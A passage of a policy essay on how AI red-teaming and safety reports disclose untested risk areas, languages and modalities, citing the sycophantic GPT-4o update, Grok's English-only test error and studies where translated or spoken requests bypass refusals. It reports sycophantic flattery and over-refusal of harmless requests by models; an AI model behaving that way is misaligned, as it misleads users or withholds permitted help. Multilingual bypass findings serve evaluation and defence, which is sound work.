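Public bodies have also published advisory documents specifically on red-teaming. Japan's AI Safety Institute has a guide for organisations that covers planning an exercise, carrying out the attacks and writing the final report, and includes a sample report. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published a discussion paper in 2024 on using red-teaming to find harmful content that generative models can produce.

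The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues proposes a question bank for people who organise or assess red-team exercises. The questions, which have no official standing, follow the order of an exercise. Before it starts, the organisers should be able to say which version of the model they will test, what safeguards it already has, what weakness they are looking for and why they chose that weakness over others. They should also describe the team, including any biases or blind spots its membership may create.

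Other questions cover the exercise itself, including how much time and computing power the testers have, what instructions they receive and what kind of access they get to the model. Afterwards, the organisers should say what reports they have written, who can read them and what the exercise cost. If they hold back or delay any details, they should justify it.

This last question covers details withheld from the report, but not tests the team never ran. A team that found a dangerous answer in Swahili and left it out would owe readers a justification. But if the team never tested in Swahili, it would have no details to withhold, so it could answer the question honestly and still leave readers thinking it had covered the language.

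The question about choosing one weakness over others is more useful, because an organiser who answers it fully will name some of the weaknesses that were excluded. The question about blind spots may also reveal unplanned omissions. If every member of a team is a chemist from California, the organisers might realise while answering that nobody on the team would recognise a dangerous answer about Kenyan elections. Both questions depend on thorough answers, since organisers are not explicitly asked what the team left untested.

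### The requests compared

The table compares seven of these texts. "Explicit" means the text names the item or asks directly for omissions or limitations of that kind. "Implied" means a more general request would naturally include the item, or the text asks testers to cover it without asking them to report on it. "As tested" means the text asks only for a description of what testers used.

| Text | Excluded risk areas | Languages | Modalities | Deployment surfaces | Model version and safeguards | Known limitations |
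|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Explicit | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied | Explicit |
| NIST Playbook, actions for MEASURE 1.1 | Explicit, with reasons | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| NIST generative AI profile, action MS-1.1-009 | Explicit, with reasons | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Network | Explicit, as "excluded aspects" | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Explicit |
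| ISED | Implied | Explicit, as tested | Implied | Implied | Version explicit, as tested; safeguards implied | Explicit |
| Feffer and colleagues, 2024 question bank | Implied | Absent | Absent | Implied | Explicit, as tested | Explicit, for the team |
| Anthropic, wellbeing guidance | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Explicit, for simulated users |

Some of these marks are matters of judgement. The Network's phrase "any excluded aspects" could include almost anything, so its row contains no "absent". A stricter reader might mark languages and modalities as absent there, since the evaluator has to think of them unaided. The rows for the Playbook and the generative AI profile cover only the actions named, and an organisation that used the whole framework would have more guidance. The comparison excludes other red-teaming guides, including those from Japan and Ofcom.

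Untested risk areas are the only omissions that several of the seven texts explicitly ask testers to state. Only ISED asks evaluators to report languages, and it asks which ones they used. None of the texts explicitly asks for a list of untested languages, modalities or deployment surfaces. This is probably because NIST designed its framework around risks, and later guidance has kept much of that structure. In a risk-based plan, a language is a condition under which a risk might appear, so a team can mark "self-harm" as tested after testing it only in English.

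### Why the Network left red-teaming out

The Network's advice has the most general wording on omissions, but the Network says the advice does not cover red-teaming. This exclusion includes automated red-teaming, such as automatic checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests. An evaluator could take this to mean that red teams need not acknowledge what they exclude.

The Network's stated reasons do not support that reading. It chose automated evaluations because new third-party evaluators will probably run them first and because they are practical at scale. It also left out five other kinds of evaluation, including tests of agents, studies of uplift and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It says these areas are important and that it may address them in future publications. The exclusion is a decision about what to write first, and the Network expresses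 no view on what red teams should report.

The Network's document is a good example of how to acknowledge exclusions. It names each kind of evaluation it excludes and explains what most of them involve. It also refers readers to other guidance on agents, uplift studies and tests in open-ended real-world settings. It gives no such reference for red-teaming, so an evaluator running a red-team exercise learns that the advice does not apply but not what to use instead.

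Acknowledging exclusions matters at least as much in red-teaming as in benchmarking. Anyone with access to a benchmark's items can check which topics and languages they contain, but a red-team exercise has no such set of items, and outsiders rarely see all of the attempts. For example, readers know that nobody asked for malicious code in Anthropic's 2022 exercise only because Ganguli and colleagues looked through the attacks and said so.

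The Network wants evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, but many red-team exercises are meant to find harms that nobody has defined. When organisers tell testers to be creative and let them decide what counts as harm, a list of excluded aspects made beforehand could be very short and would be of little use. After the exercise, organisers can sort the attempts by topic, language and modality and list the areas with few or none. A red team that wanted to follow the Network's principle would therefore have to acknowledge exclusions before the exercise and gaps after it, although the Network's wording covers only the exclusions.

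Another objection is that a public list of untested areas might help attackers by showing them where developers may not have looked. To address a related risk, ISED advises evaluators not to publish adversarial techniques, prompts or anything else that could help someone misuse a model. It also advises them to give whatever high-level description they safely can, and to share more sensitive details with developers and trusted government bodies. A statement that testers used only English contains no technique, and an attacker could learn as much by trying a few prompts in another language. A note that a particular filter was never tested against a particular method of disguising text would be more useful to an attacker, so the case for telling only the developer is stronger there.

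Red teams can therefore find explicit wording, but mainly in guidance written for a broader purpose. NIST's request to document unmeasured risks covers red-teaming without naming it, and ISED's advice on limitations applies to all evaluators. The question bank is the only text in the table written for red teams, and it includes no direct request for a list of what went untested. One question bank is weak evidence about red-teaming guidance as a whole, but it does show how easily the omission can happen. The organisers of an English-only exercise could truthfully answer every question in it, from the model version to the cost of testing, without mentioning that they had tried no other language.

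## Risk areas left out of the test

A red team can say which risk areas it left out only by comparing its tests with a list of harms, and published lists differ widely. The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has twelve entries:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements made confidently
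- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- "human-AI configuration", which includes over-reliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security, which includes hacking
- intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- problems with components from other suppliers

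A developer might test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, helps them hack, or resists human control. These tests would cover parts of two of the twelve areas on NIST's list and leave out the other ten. The tests of human control match no area on the list because NIST included only risks for which there was evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

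What counts as left out depends on the list of risks used. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories for outside auditors: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour (including loss of control), information security (such as theft of the model or of users' data), and harms that arise when people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. The developer has tested parts of two of these. It has tested none of the seven categories in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025): bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

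| Harm | NIST | Brundage and colleagues | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Named | Named | Not named |
| Loss of human control | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Emotional dependence | Named | Named | Not named |
| Bias against a social group | Named | Not named | Named |
| Environmental costs | Named | Not named | Named |
| Copyright infringement | Named | Not named | Not named |
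| Poor conditions for data labellers | Not named | Not named | Named |

The lists differ mostly because they have different purposes. Reuel and colleagues wanted harms that a developer can assess before anyone builds a product on the model. Brundage and colleagues wanted harms that an auditor can link directly to a company's conduct, so they left out slow changes such as people losing skills they no longer practise. A developer that claims to have tested "all major risk areas" therefore tells readers very little unless it also names the list it used.

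The entries also need to be narrow enough to show which risks were tested. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the tests that eight developers had published for their 2025 models and found that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but neither ran nor commissioned any evaluation of chemical ones. NIST's list puts both under one entry, "CBRN", so a reader who saw it ticked would probably assume that Anthropic had tested for both.

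One way to check a list of risk areas is to compare it with harms that have already happened. Brundage and colleagues did this with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. Their four categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve general-purpose AI and those that did little damage. This is good evidence that the list doesn't miss any major known kind of harm, but the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

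### How a harm drops out of the plan

Sometimes whoever commissions or funds the testing limits it to some harms. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. Ministers insisted that its work would not change. Meyer (2025), reporting for *Fortune*, noted that the institute had previously focused partly on societal risks, including misinformation and bias.

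This exclusion is unusually clear and comes with a reason, but it appears in a press release. Someone who reads in a system card that the institute tested a model may never see the exclusion, so the developer would have to repeat it in the card.

Testers can also miss a harm because it isn't on their list. Brundage and colleagues compared their four categories with the risks in companies' safety policies, two American state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company policies and the EU code partly covered harms of interaction, such as emotional dependence, but the state laws did not cover them. A developer that based its test plan on those two laws could complete the plan without testing for emotional dependence, even though no one had decided to leave it out.

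In other cases the law prevents testing. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers said that developers could not test whether their models would produce child sexual abuse images, because creating or possessing such an image is a crime even for a tester. A memorandum to the UK Parliament said that developers therefore "cannot identify when safeguards fail". Meanwhile, reports of AI-generated abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had risen from 199 to 426 in a year.

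The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a power for ministers to permit such testing. Testers need authorisation under regulations, so the Act alone does not open the area to every red team. In the United States, Stanford researchers have asked Congress for a similar protection, Tech Policy Press reported.

Testers who cannot test an illegal harm directly can try lawful requests that resemble it. The Tech Coalition recommends this and acknowledges that the legal limits restrict what testers can learn from the results. Testers who rely on such substitutes should disclose this in their report. Otherwise, readers could take "tested for child safety" to mean that testers measured the model's response to the illegal request, when they inferred it from responses to other requests.

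A developer can also use a legal barrier as an excuse for not testing. The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that American law deters companies from testing for illegal sexual content, but doubts that xAI, the developer of Grok, was much interested in making its model safer. A developer can answer such doubts by stating which tests the law prevented and which lawful tests it ran instead.

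Secrecy has a similar effect. Anthropic explains that information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company has difficulty evaluating the risk alone, so it works with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the weapons stockpile. According to Anthropic, when the two built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, the agency had to keep some information classified, so they tested the filter on hundreds of artificial examples generated from the agency's prompts. The area was tested, but outsiders cannot fully check how well. A coverage statement can still name the area, the agency and the kind of material the developer had to withhold.

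### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

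The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI normally ran four kinds of checks before such an update. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one. OpenAI also red-teams frontier models and risky new products, but it does not say whether it red-teamed this update.

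No test in OpenAI's release process for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it. Some expert testers still said that the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its change in tone. The automated tests generally looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

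OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even if it couldn't measure them precisely. It also planned an optional early trial for users and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

OpenAI had the information it needed to name this omission in a coverage statement before the release. The Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Comparing that document with the list of release tests would have shown that the company was not measuring a behaviour it discouraged. Anthropic researchers had also published a test for one form of sycophancy in 2023. A sentence such as "we have no release test for sycophancy, and some testers noticed a change in tone" would have been accurate on 23 April.

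It is less clear that anyone would have written that sycophancy was not tested. The Model Spec covers many behaviours, and sycophancy stands out among the untested ones mainly in hindsight. There was also nowhere to publish such a sentence. OpenAI issued system cards only for big launches, and it did not proactively announce this update because it expected the changes to be subtle. Its release notes contained too little about them. OpenAI has since promised to describe known limitations even for small updates.

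The statement might have helped the people deciding whether to release the model, even though they couldn't have used it to predict what went wrong. They would have learned from it that their good results came from tests that couldn't detect the problem. The user trial was particularly weak evidence, since people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

NIST's 2024 list had an entry for emotional entanglement but not for flattery. Newer lists and reports include it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of tests with 94 dimensions, lists flattery by name. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, and xAI tested Grok 4.20.

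A single entry for sycophancy may still be too broad, because results can vary by test and by topic. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model changed 4% of its factual answers after a misleading hint from the user, down from 7% for Grok 4. In a different test, which compared answers to users with opposite opinions, the rate of substantially different answers fell only from 36% to 35%. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes an Anthropic study of people seeking personal guidance from Claude, which found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

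### Where the outside testers look

The outside testing described in the Grok 4.20 card also concentrated on extreme risks. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model and asked them to probe what it would refuse. They tested "a variety of domains, with a focus on catastrophic risk". Outside evaluators also audited the model for deception and scheming. xAI does not name the evaluators, list the domains or give their results separately, so a reader cannot tell which risk areas were left out or whether, for instance, advice on self-harm was tested.

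xAI's own tests in the card cover refusals, hacking, weapons, manipulation, deception, sycophancy and overconfidence. There are no results on bias, leaks of personal data or copyright. The company says it emphasises biological weapons because they probably have the greatest potential scale of harm and because AI may make them much easier to build.

Other developers make similar choices. In the first Risk Report under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The small supply of evaluators also limits which risks are tested. Brundage and colleagues describe a few specialised private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and a few government agencies. Many of the private organisations focus on particular risks. Evaluators often have only days or weeks with a model and usually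 test for harm in a single use, so they can easily miss a slow harm such as emotional dependence.

Reuel and colleagues measured how much detail reports give about the other harms. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 post-release sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each for detail on their seven social impacts. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. They also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models.

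Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Some of this difference arises because the researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each kind of impact, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every impact it omitted. The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. Even without the comparison, the developers' low average means that a typical report gave each impact less than a vague mention. Only about 8% of developers' reports included anything on the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

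Average scores mostly fell. For models released in the third quarter of 2022, developers averaged 2.25 on environmental costs; three years later they averaged 0.18. On bias, the average fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 the next quarter. Each quarterly average covers only 4 to 22 models, so a few releases can change it a lot.

The study cannot show that work on catastrophic risks displaced work on social ones. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out reports by the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, because those covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Their results suggest that outsiders study social harms extensively once a model is public. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that of 2,182 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025, only 28, or 1.3%, concerned control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while 422 concerned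 red-teaming. That count misses company and institute reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risks appears. Still, the concentration on catastrophic risks seems to be a feature of the tests that developers arrange, often before release, and not of outside research in general.

### Should testers concentrate on the worst harms?

There is a good case for giving priority to severe risks such as weapons. NIST says that organisations may wish to allocate resources by the severity and likelihood of harm, and working instructions for making a pathogen could lead to far more deaths than a biased job advert. Some harms are also much harder to reverse. OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic model within days, but no company can take back instructions that a terrorist has already copied. Anyone can test a public model for bias, whereas testing for weapons risks may require experts, secret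 information or a version of the model without safeguards, none of which an ordinary researcher can get.

Tests before release may also reveal relatively little about social harms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that AI's effects on society are diffuse and therefore difficult to characterise with confidence.

A moderate harm can become a large one when enough people use the product. If the April update had seriously harmed one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, it would have harmed 50,000 people. Some harms fall mainly on groups with little influence over what gets tested. When the British institute dropped its focus on bias, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

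Leaving social harms to outside researchers works only where they can get the evidence. They can measure bias by sending prompts to a model, but they need the developer's records to find out how much energy it used to train the model or how much it paid its data labellers.

Severity also doesn't explain all the omissions. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies stopped reporting environmental impacts because they did not want to look bad. These are two remarks from ten interviews, but they fit the decline in environmental reporting, in which developers stopped publishing figures they had once been able to produce.

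Concentration also makes testers less likely to find harms that nobody has listed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes judging testing by how efficiently it searches for known harms and how quickly it finds new ones. It recommends using automation to search for known harms and involving people from outside the developers' circle on a lasting basis to find new ones.

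There is a strong case for testing severe harms first when time is short, especially before release. This justifies a narrow scope but not leaving the exclusions unstated, since listing the untested areas takes almost no time. xAI could have kept its evaluators focused on catastrophic risk and added one sentence naming the domains they did not test. A counselling service considering Grok would want to know whether self-harm was one of them.

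## Languages and modalities outside the test

If xAI had told the counselling service that its outside testers covered self-harm, the service would still need to know which languages the testers used and whether they typed or spoke their requests. Models often respond differently to the same request when only the language or modality changes, and the response can be safer or less safe.

### What counts as testing a language

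A claim to have tested Swahili should mean at least that testers sent the model requests in Swahili and that a person or program able to judge the answers graded them. Testers can do this in several ways, which find different failures.

The cheapest way to test a model in other languages is to translate an existing set of English requests. This makes results easy to compare across languages, but a bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to check 945 translations in MultiJail, a public set of harmful requests. The speakers rated 40 of them poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. In one case "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a model's answer would not show how it handles requests for help stealing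 a car.

Native speakers can also write requests and grade answers, which matters because AI graders are less reliable in some languages than in others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human graders disagreed with an AI grader about 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, and the AI grader accepted the answer. A developer that relied on such a grader could truthfully report that it had tested Japanese and still have missed many failures.

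A language can also have several dialects and scripts. Before translating anything into Cantonese, the Canadian team in the joint exercise had to decide which version to use, and chose the Hong Kong dialect in traditional Chinese characters. Machine translation repeatedly produced Mandarin and simplified characters instead, so a team without a Cantonese speaker might have tested the wrong language without noticing.

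What counts as harmful also depends on the place. The Canadian team judged answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the requests no longer tested for harm. For example, one concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada on 1 January 2016. A test set translated from English may also omit harms that matter locally. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, includes requests about caste stereotypes and election rumours. Judgements of the answers varied widely across models and languages.

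Many people mix languages in a single message, and testing each language separately doesn't cover this. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested mixed-language requests on four models that refused between 88.4% and 99.5% of 190 harmful requests written entirely in English. It recommends that testers record which part of a request was in which language, because "English and Spanish" could describe several different tests.

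### The same requests in English and other languages

The widest recent comparison covers 60 languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful English requests and made further versions that referred to local groups, events and institutions. They also wrote harmless requests with the same structure. For each of eight open models, the table gives the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully, then the share of harmless requests it refused.

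| Model | Original English | Translated | Adapted to local culture | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
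| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

Judged only on the English results, Olmo would be one of the three safest of the eight models and Llama the worst. In translation, Olmo was the worst and Llama was in the middle. Olmo had no failures on the 200 English requests. If those were a random sample of similar requests, its true failure rate in English would be below about 1.5%, compared with 13.7% in translation. The translated versions also varied some details of the requests, so language may not explain the whole difference. However, Olmo's rate also rose, from 2.8% to 10.7%, on a second set of 500 requests in 44 languages.

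The locally adapted requests produced fewer failures than the translated ones for most models, but a closer comparison by Neuwinger and colleagues suggests that translation alone is not enough. When they kept the wording fixed and changed only the names and references, the local and generic versions caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours they triggered were the same. A team that used only translations would have missed many of the failures that the local versions found.

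The table also shows that some newer models have narrowed the difference. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS had failure rates below 1% in every column for harmful requests, and the failure rate in translation fell from 10.1% to 1.9% in the newer version of Apertus-8B. But the new Apertus also refused a quarter of the harmless requests, up from a tenth, and GPT-OSS refused almost a third. These figures probably overstate how often the models refused harmless requests, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Qwen3.5 refused only 3.5% of harmless requests on this set, although it refused 17% on the second.

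Commercial models also differ in which languages they fail in most often. Zhang and colleagues sent 315 requests in ten languages, ten times each, to models from five companies. They ran most models at four settings that control how varied the answers are, which gave 61 configurations and 1.9 million responses. OpenAI's models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. Grok models failed more in English, giving harmful answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, but 16 of those were Grok models at various settings, so fewer than 22 different models behaved this way. A second set of requests produced the same pattern in 22 of 53 configurations.

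Other tests of Grok found the opposite. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, report that under one type of attack Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of this model. Which language is weaker can therefore depend on the kind of request, so a statement that a model is "safer in Chinese" needs to name the attacks used in the test.

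Ma and colleagues also publish a "multilingual safety" score, 77.5% for GPT-5.2, based on tests in 18 languages. The score measures how accurately a model labels other people's requests and answers as safe or unsafe, as a content moderator would. A reader could easily mistake it for a measure of what the model itself says when someone asks for something harmful.

A lower failure rate in another language may also reflect the model's weaker grasp of that language. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), two small models refused adversarial requests 27.8 and 41.1 percentage points more often in Bengali than in English. The answers they did give outside English were also less harmful. The paper attributes this to the models' difficulty following long, elaborate requests in those languages rather than to greater safety. If so, a new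 version with better Bengali could be more dangerous in it. Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Grok and found that only 2.2% of answers showed incomprehension. After they corrected for it, the failure rate in English was still six to nine points higher than in any of the less-resourced languages (those with relatively little training text).

### Inputs, outputs and combinations

"We tested audio" is as ambiguous as "we tested Swahili". Testers may have spoken to the model and read its answers, or typed to it and listened, and some harms occur only with audio input or only with audio output. For example, a model that accepts audio input may identify a stranger from a recording of their voice. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model's audio output began imitating the user's voice without being asked, which a tester who graded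 only transcripts would have missed.

Tests of single modalities also don't cover their combinations. A photograph of a laboratory bench and the question "what should I add next?" are each harmless, but together they could be a request for help with a weapon. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) summarises research indicating that harm in audio can arise from the combination of speaker, background sounds and words, so testing audio only by reading harmful text aloud is incomplete.

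The GPT-4o card is unusually specific about which combinations of modalities were tested. Ten outside testers began with audio and text. Thirty testers in the next phase could also send images, and 65 in the third could also receive them. In the last phase, 65 testers used the phone app, sending audio and video and receiving audio. These details show that video was tested only in the last phase and only in the app, which a summary such as "tested across text, audio, image and video" would have left out.

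For *RedVox* (2026), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues recruited 52 researchers to record harmful and stereotyped statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and sent the recordings to eight models with a short typed question. They also sent typed versions of the requests, either alone or with a recording of silence or background noise. Speech generally produced the highest share of harmful or borderline answers, from 10% to 44% depending on the model.

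The typed version differed slightly in form from the spoken one, so the wording may explain part of the difference in results. The recordings of silence and noise provide a cleaner comparison because the text was the same with and without them. For Voxtral, an open model, adding a recording with no speech raised the share of harmful or borderline answers by up to 20 percentage points. The other open models mostly showed smaller increases. A developer that tested only typed requests would have had no reason to expect these increases.

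The models gave fully harmful answers to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in the other four languages. The English set contained extra requests, so the comparison is imperfect, but almost every model had a higher rate outside English. Voxtral's rate was 28% in Spanish and French, 15 points above its English rate. All five languages are European and have plenty of training data, so the results may not hold for languages with less.

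The three commercial models that Savoldi and colleagues tested did much better, giving fully harmful answers to at most 3.1% of requests. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest, but 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because it had misinterpreted the request. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) also found that refusals carried over from text to audio with little loss, and that Gemini models refused more often in audio. Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of harmful requests in clean recordings. Whether a direct request is typed or spoken now makes little difference in some leading models, but the open models in *RedVox* show that a reader cannot assume this of a model that has not been tested in audio.

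### Six languages and forty-five

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names the languages of its refusal tests. The company wrote requests for help with serious crimes, translated them into several languages and sent the model thousands of requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. This is the kind of list that Canada's industry department asks evaluators to give, and a customer in Nairobi can see at once that Swahili is missing.

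xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) disclosed an error in the results of the company's previous cards, "where only the English prompts were evaluated". The scope had included six languages, so five were presented as tested when they had not been.

xAI deserves credit for publishing the correction. The way it reported the results had made the error hard to see. The Grok 4 card gives one answer rate for all languages together, 0.00 without attacks designed to get round the safeguards. A table with a row for each language would probably have exposed the problem, because five rows would have been empty. A pooled rate can mislead even when the tests run correctly. If each of six languages supplies a sixth of the requests, a model could answer 2.9% of the harmful requests in Arabic, refuse everything else and still score 0.00 after rounding. xAI names the same six languages in its card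 for Grok 4.20.

The Grok 4 card is clearer about modality. xAI writes that it used only text questions in its tests of chemical and biological knowledge, including the text-only part of a virology test that also has questions with images. Readers therefore know that the score doesn't show whether Grok 4 could interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

According to OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. The figure of 45 counts the languages the testers spoke, not the languages they tested. A tester who speaks Yoruba would count towards it even if they made every attempt in English or tried only one sentence in Yoruba. The card lists "multilingual observations" among the areas the testers covered, so some of them did test other languages, but the figure doesn't show which ones, for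 which harms or how thoroughly.

Some of the card's results separate English from other languages. A filter that detects when GPT-4o departs from its approved voices caught every meaningful deviation in both groups. OpenAI also acknowledged that its moderation might cause too many refusals in non-English conversations. These disclosures are useful, but "non-English" could mean one language or many.

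The card also discloses the limits of OpenAI's audio testing. The company converted its existing text tests into synthetic speech and played them to GPT-4o, which avoided unsafe answers in 99% of the typed tests and 100% of the spoken ones. OpenAI cautioned that synthetic speech may not represent what users send, and that intonation, background noise and cross-talk (people speaking over one another) might change the model's behaviour. An error could also come from the speech generator instead of the model. OpenAI usually graded only the words of the model's answer, so the score could miss sound effects or a strange voice.

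The test showed only that refusals carried over to clear, artificial speech. A reader who saw just the 100% figure might think that spoken requests were safer than typed ones.

Real voices are a better test but are hard to collect. Only half of the participants in *RedVox* agreed to the public release of their recordings, and 61.5% of those surveyed said they would be uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves speaking harmful content. Many worried that someone might recognise their voice. Developers will probably keep using synthetic speech for much of their testing, so OpenAI's caution is a good model for reporting it.

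### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, which covers tests of whether AI models will help with weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks. Public tests of these dangers are especially concentrated in English, although attackers may speak any language. Multilingual safety tests mostly cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

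The Forum notes that models may behave differently in languages with little training data, in dialects, in mixed-language messages, in alternative scripts, and when an agent reads a document in another language. It also lists cultural problems. For instance, an answer that is low-risk elsewhere could significantly help an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials. The Forum further warns that an English-only test may underestimate what a model knows, because some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages. A null result in English is therefore weak evidence about the model's abilities, apart from the question of whether it would refuse.

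The Forum notes that it is still unclear whether failures outside English come from the model or from the filters around it. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that developers can fix the right part.

Expert testers are scarce. The Forum says that fluency alone is not enough, so a biological test in Korean needs a fluent speaker who also knows enough biology to recognise dangerous help. The questions may be hazardous, and each outside translator or translation service is another way they could leak. Export controls may also limit who can see them.

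The Forum therefore proposes testing languages in tiers. A developer would test some languages fully, choosing them by number of speakers, known threats, and variety of scripts and language families. It would give further languages basic coverage and set a minimum standard for those with few resources. Tests of whether attackers can get around safeguards should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, since an attacker can choose a language that few customers speak.

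The Forum recommends that native speakers write the test requests and that developers check AI graders separately in each language. Tests should include images and audio as well as text. Developers should report results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by method, rather than as "a single aggregate score". They should also report how far graders disagreed. The single rate in the Grok 4 card would not meet this standard.

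The brief recommends that developers document the trade-offs behind their choice of coverage. A developer that followed all its advice would name the tested languages and explain why it chose them, but the brief does not explicitly recommend listing the untested ones. The advice is voluntary and covers only CBRN and cyber risks.

### Why name the languages when there are thousands?

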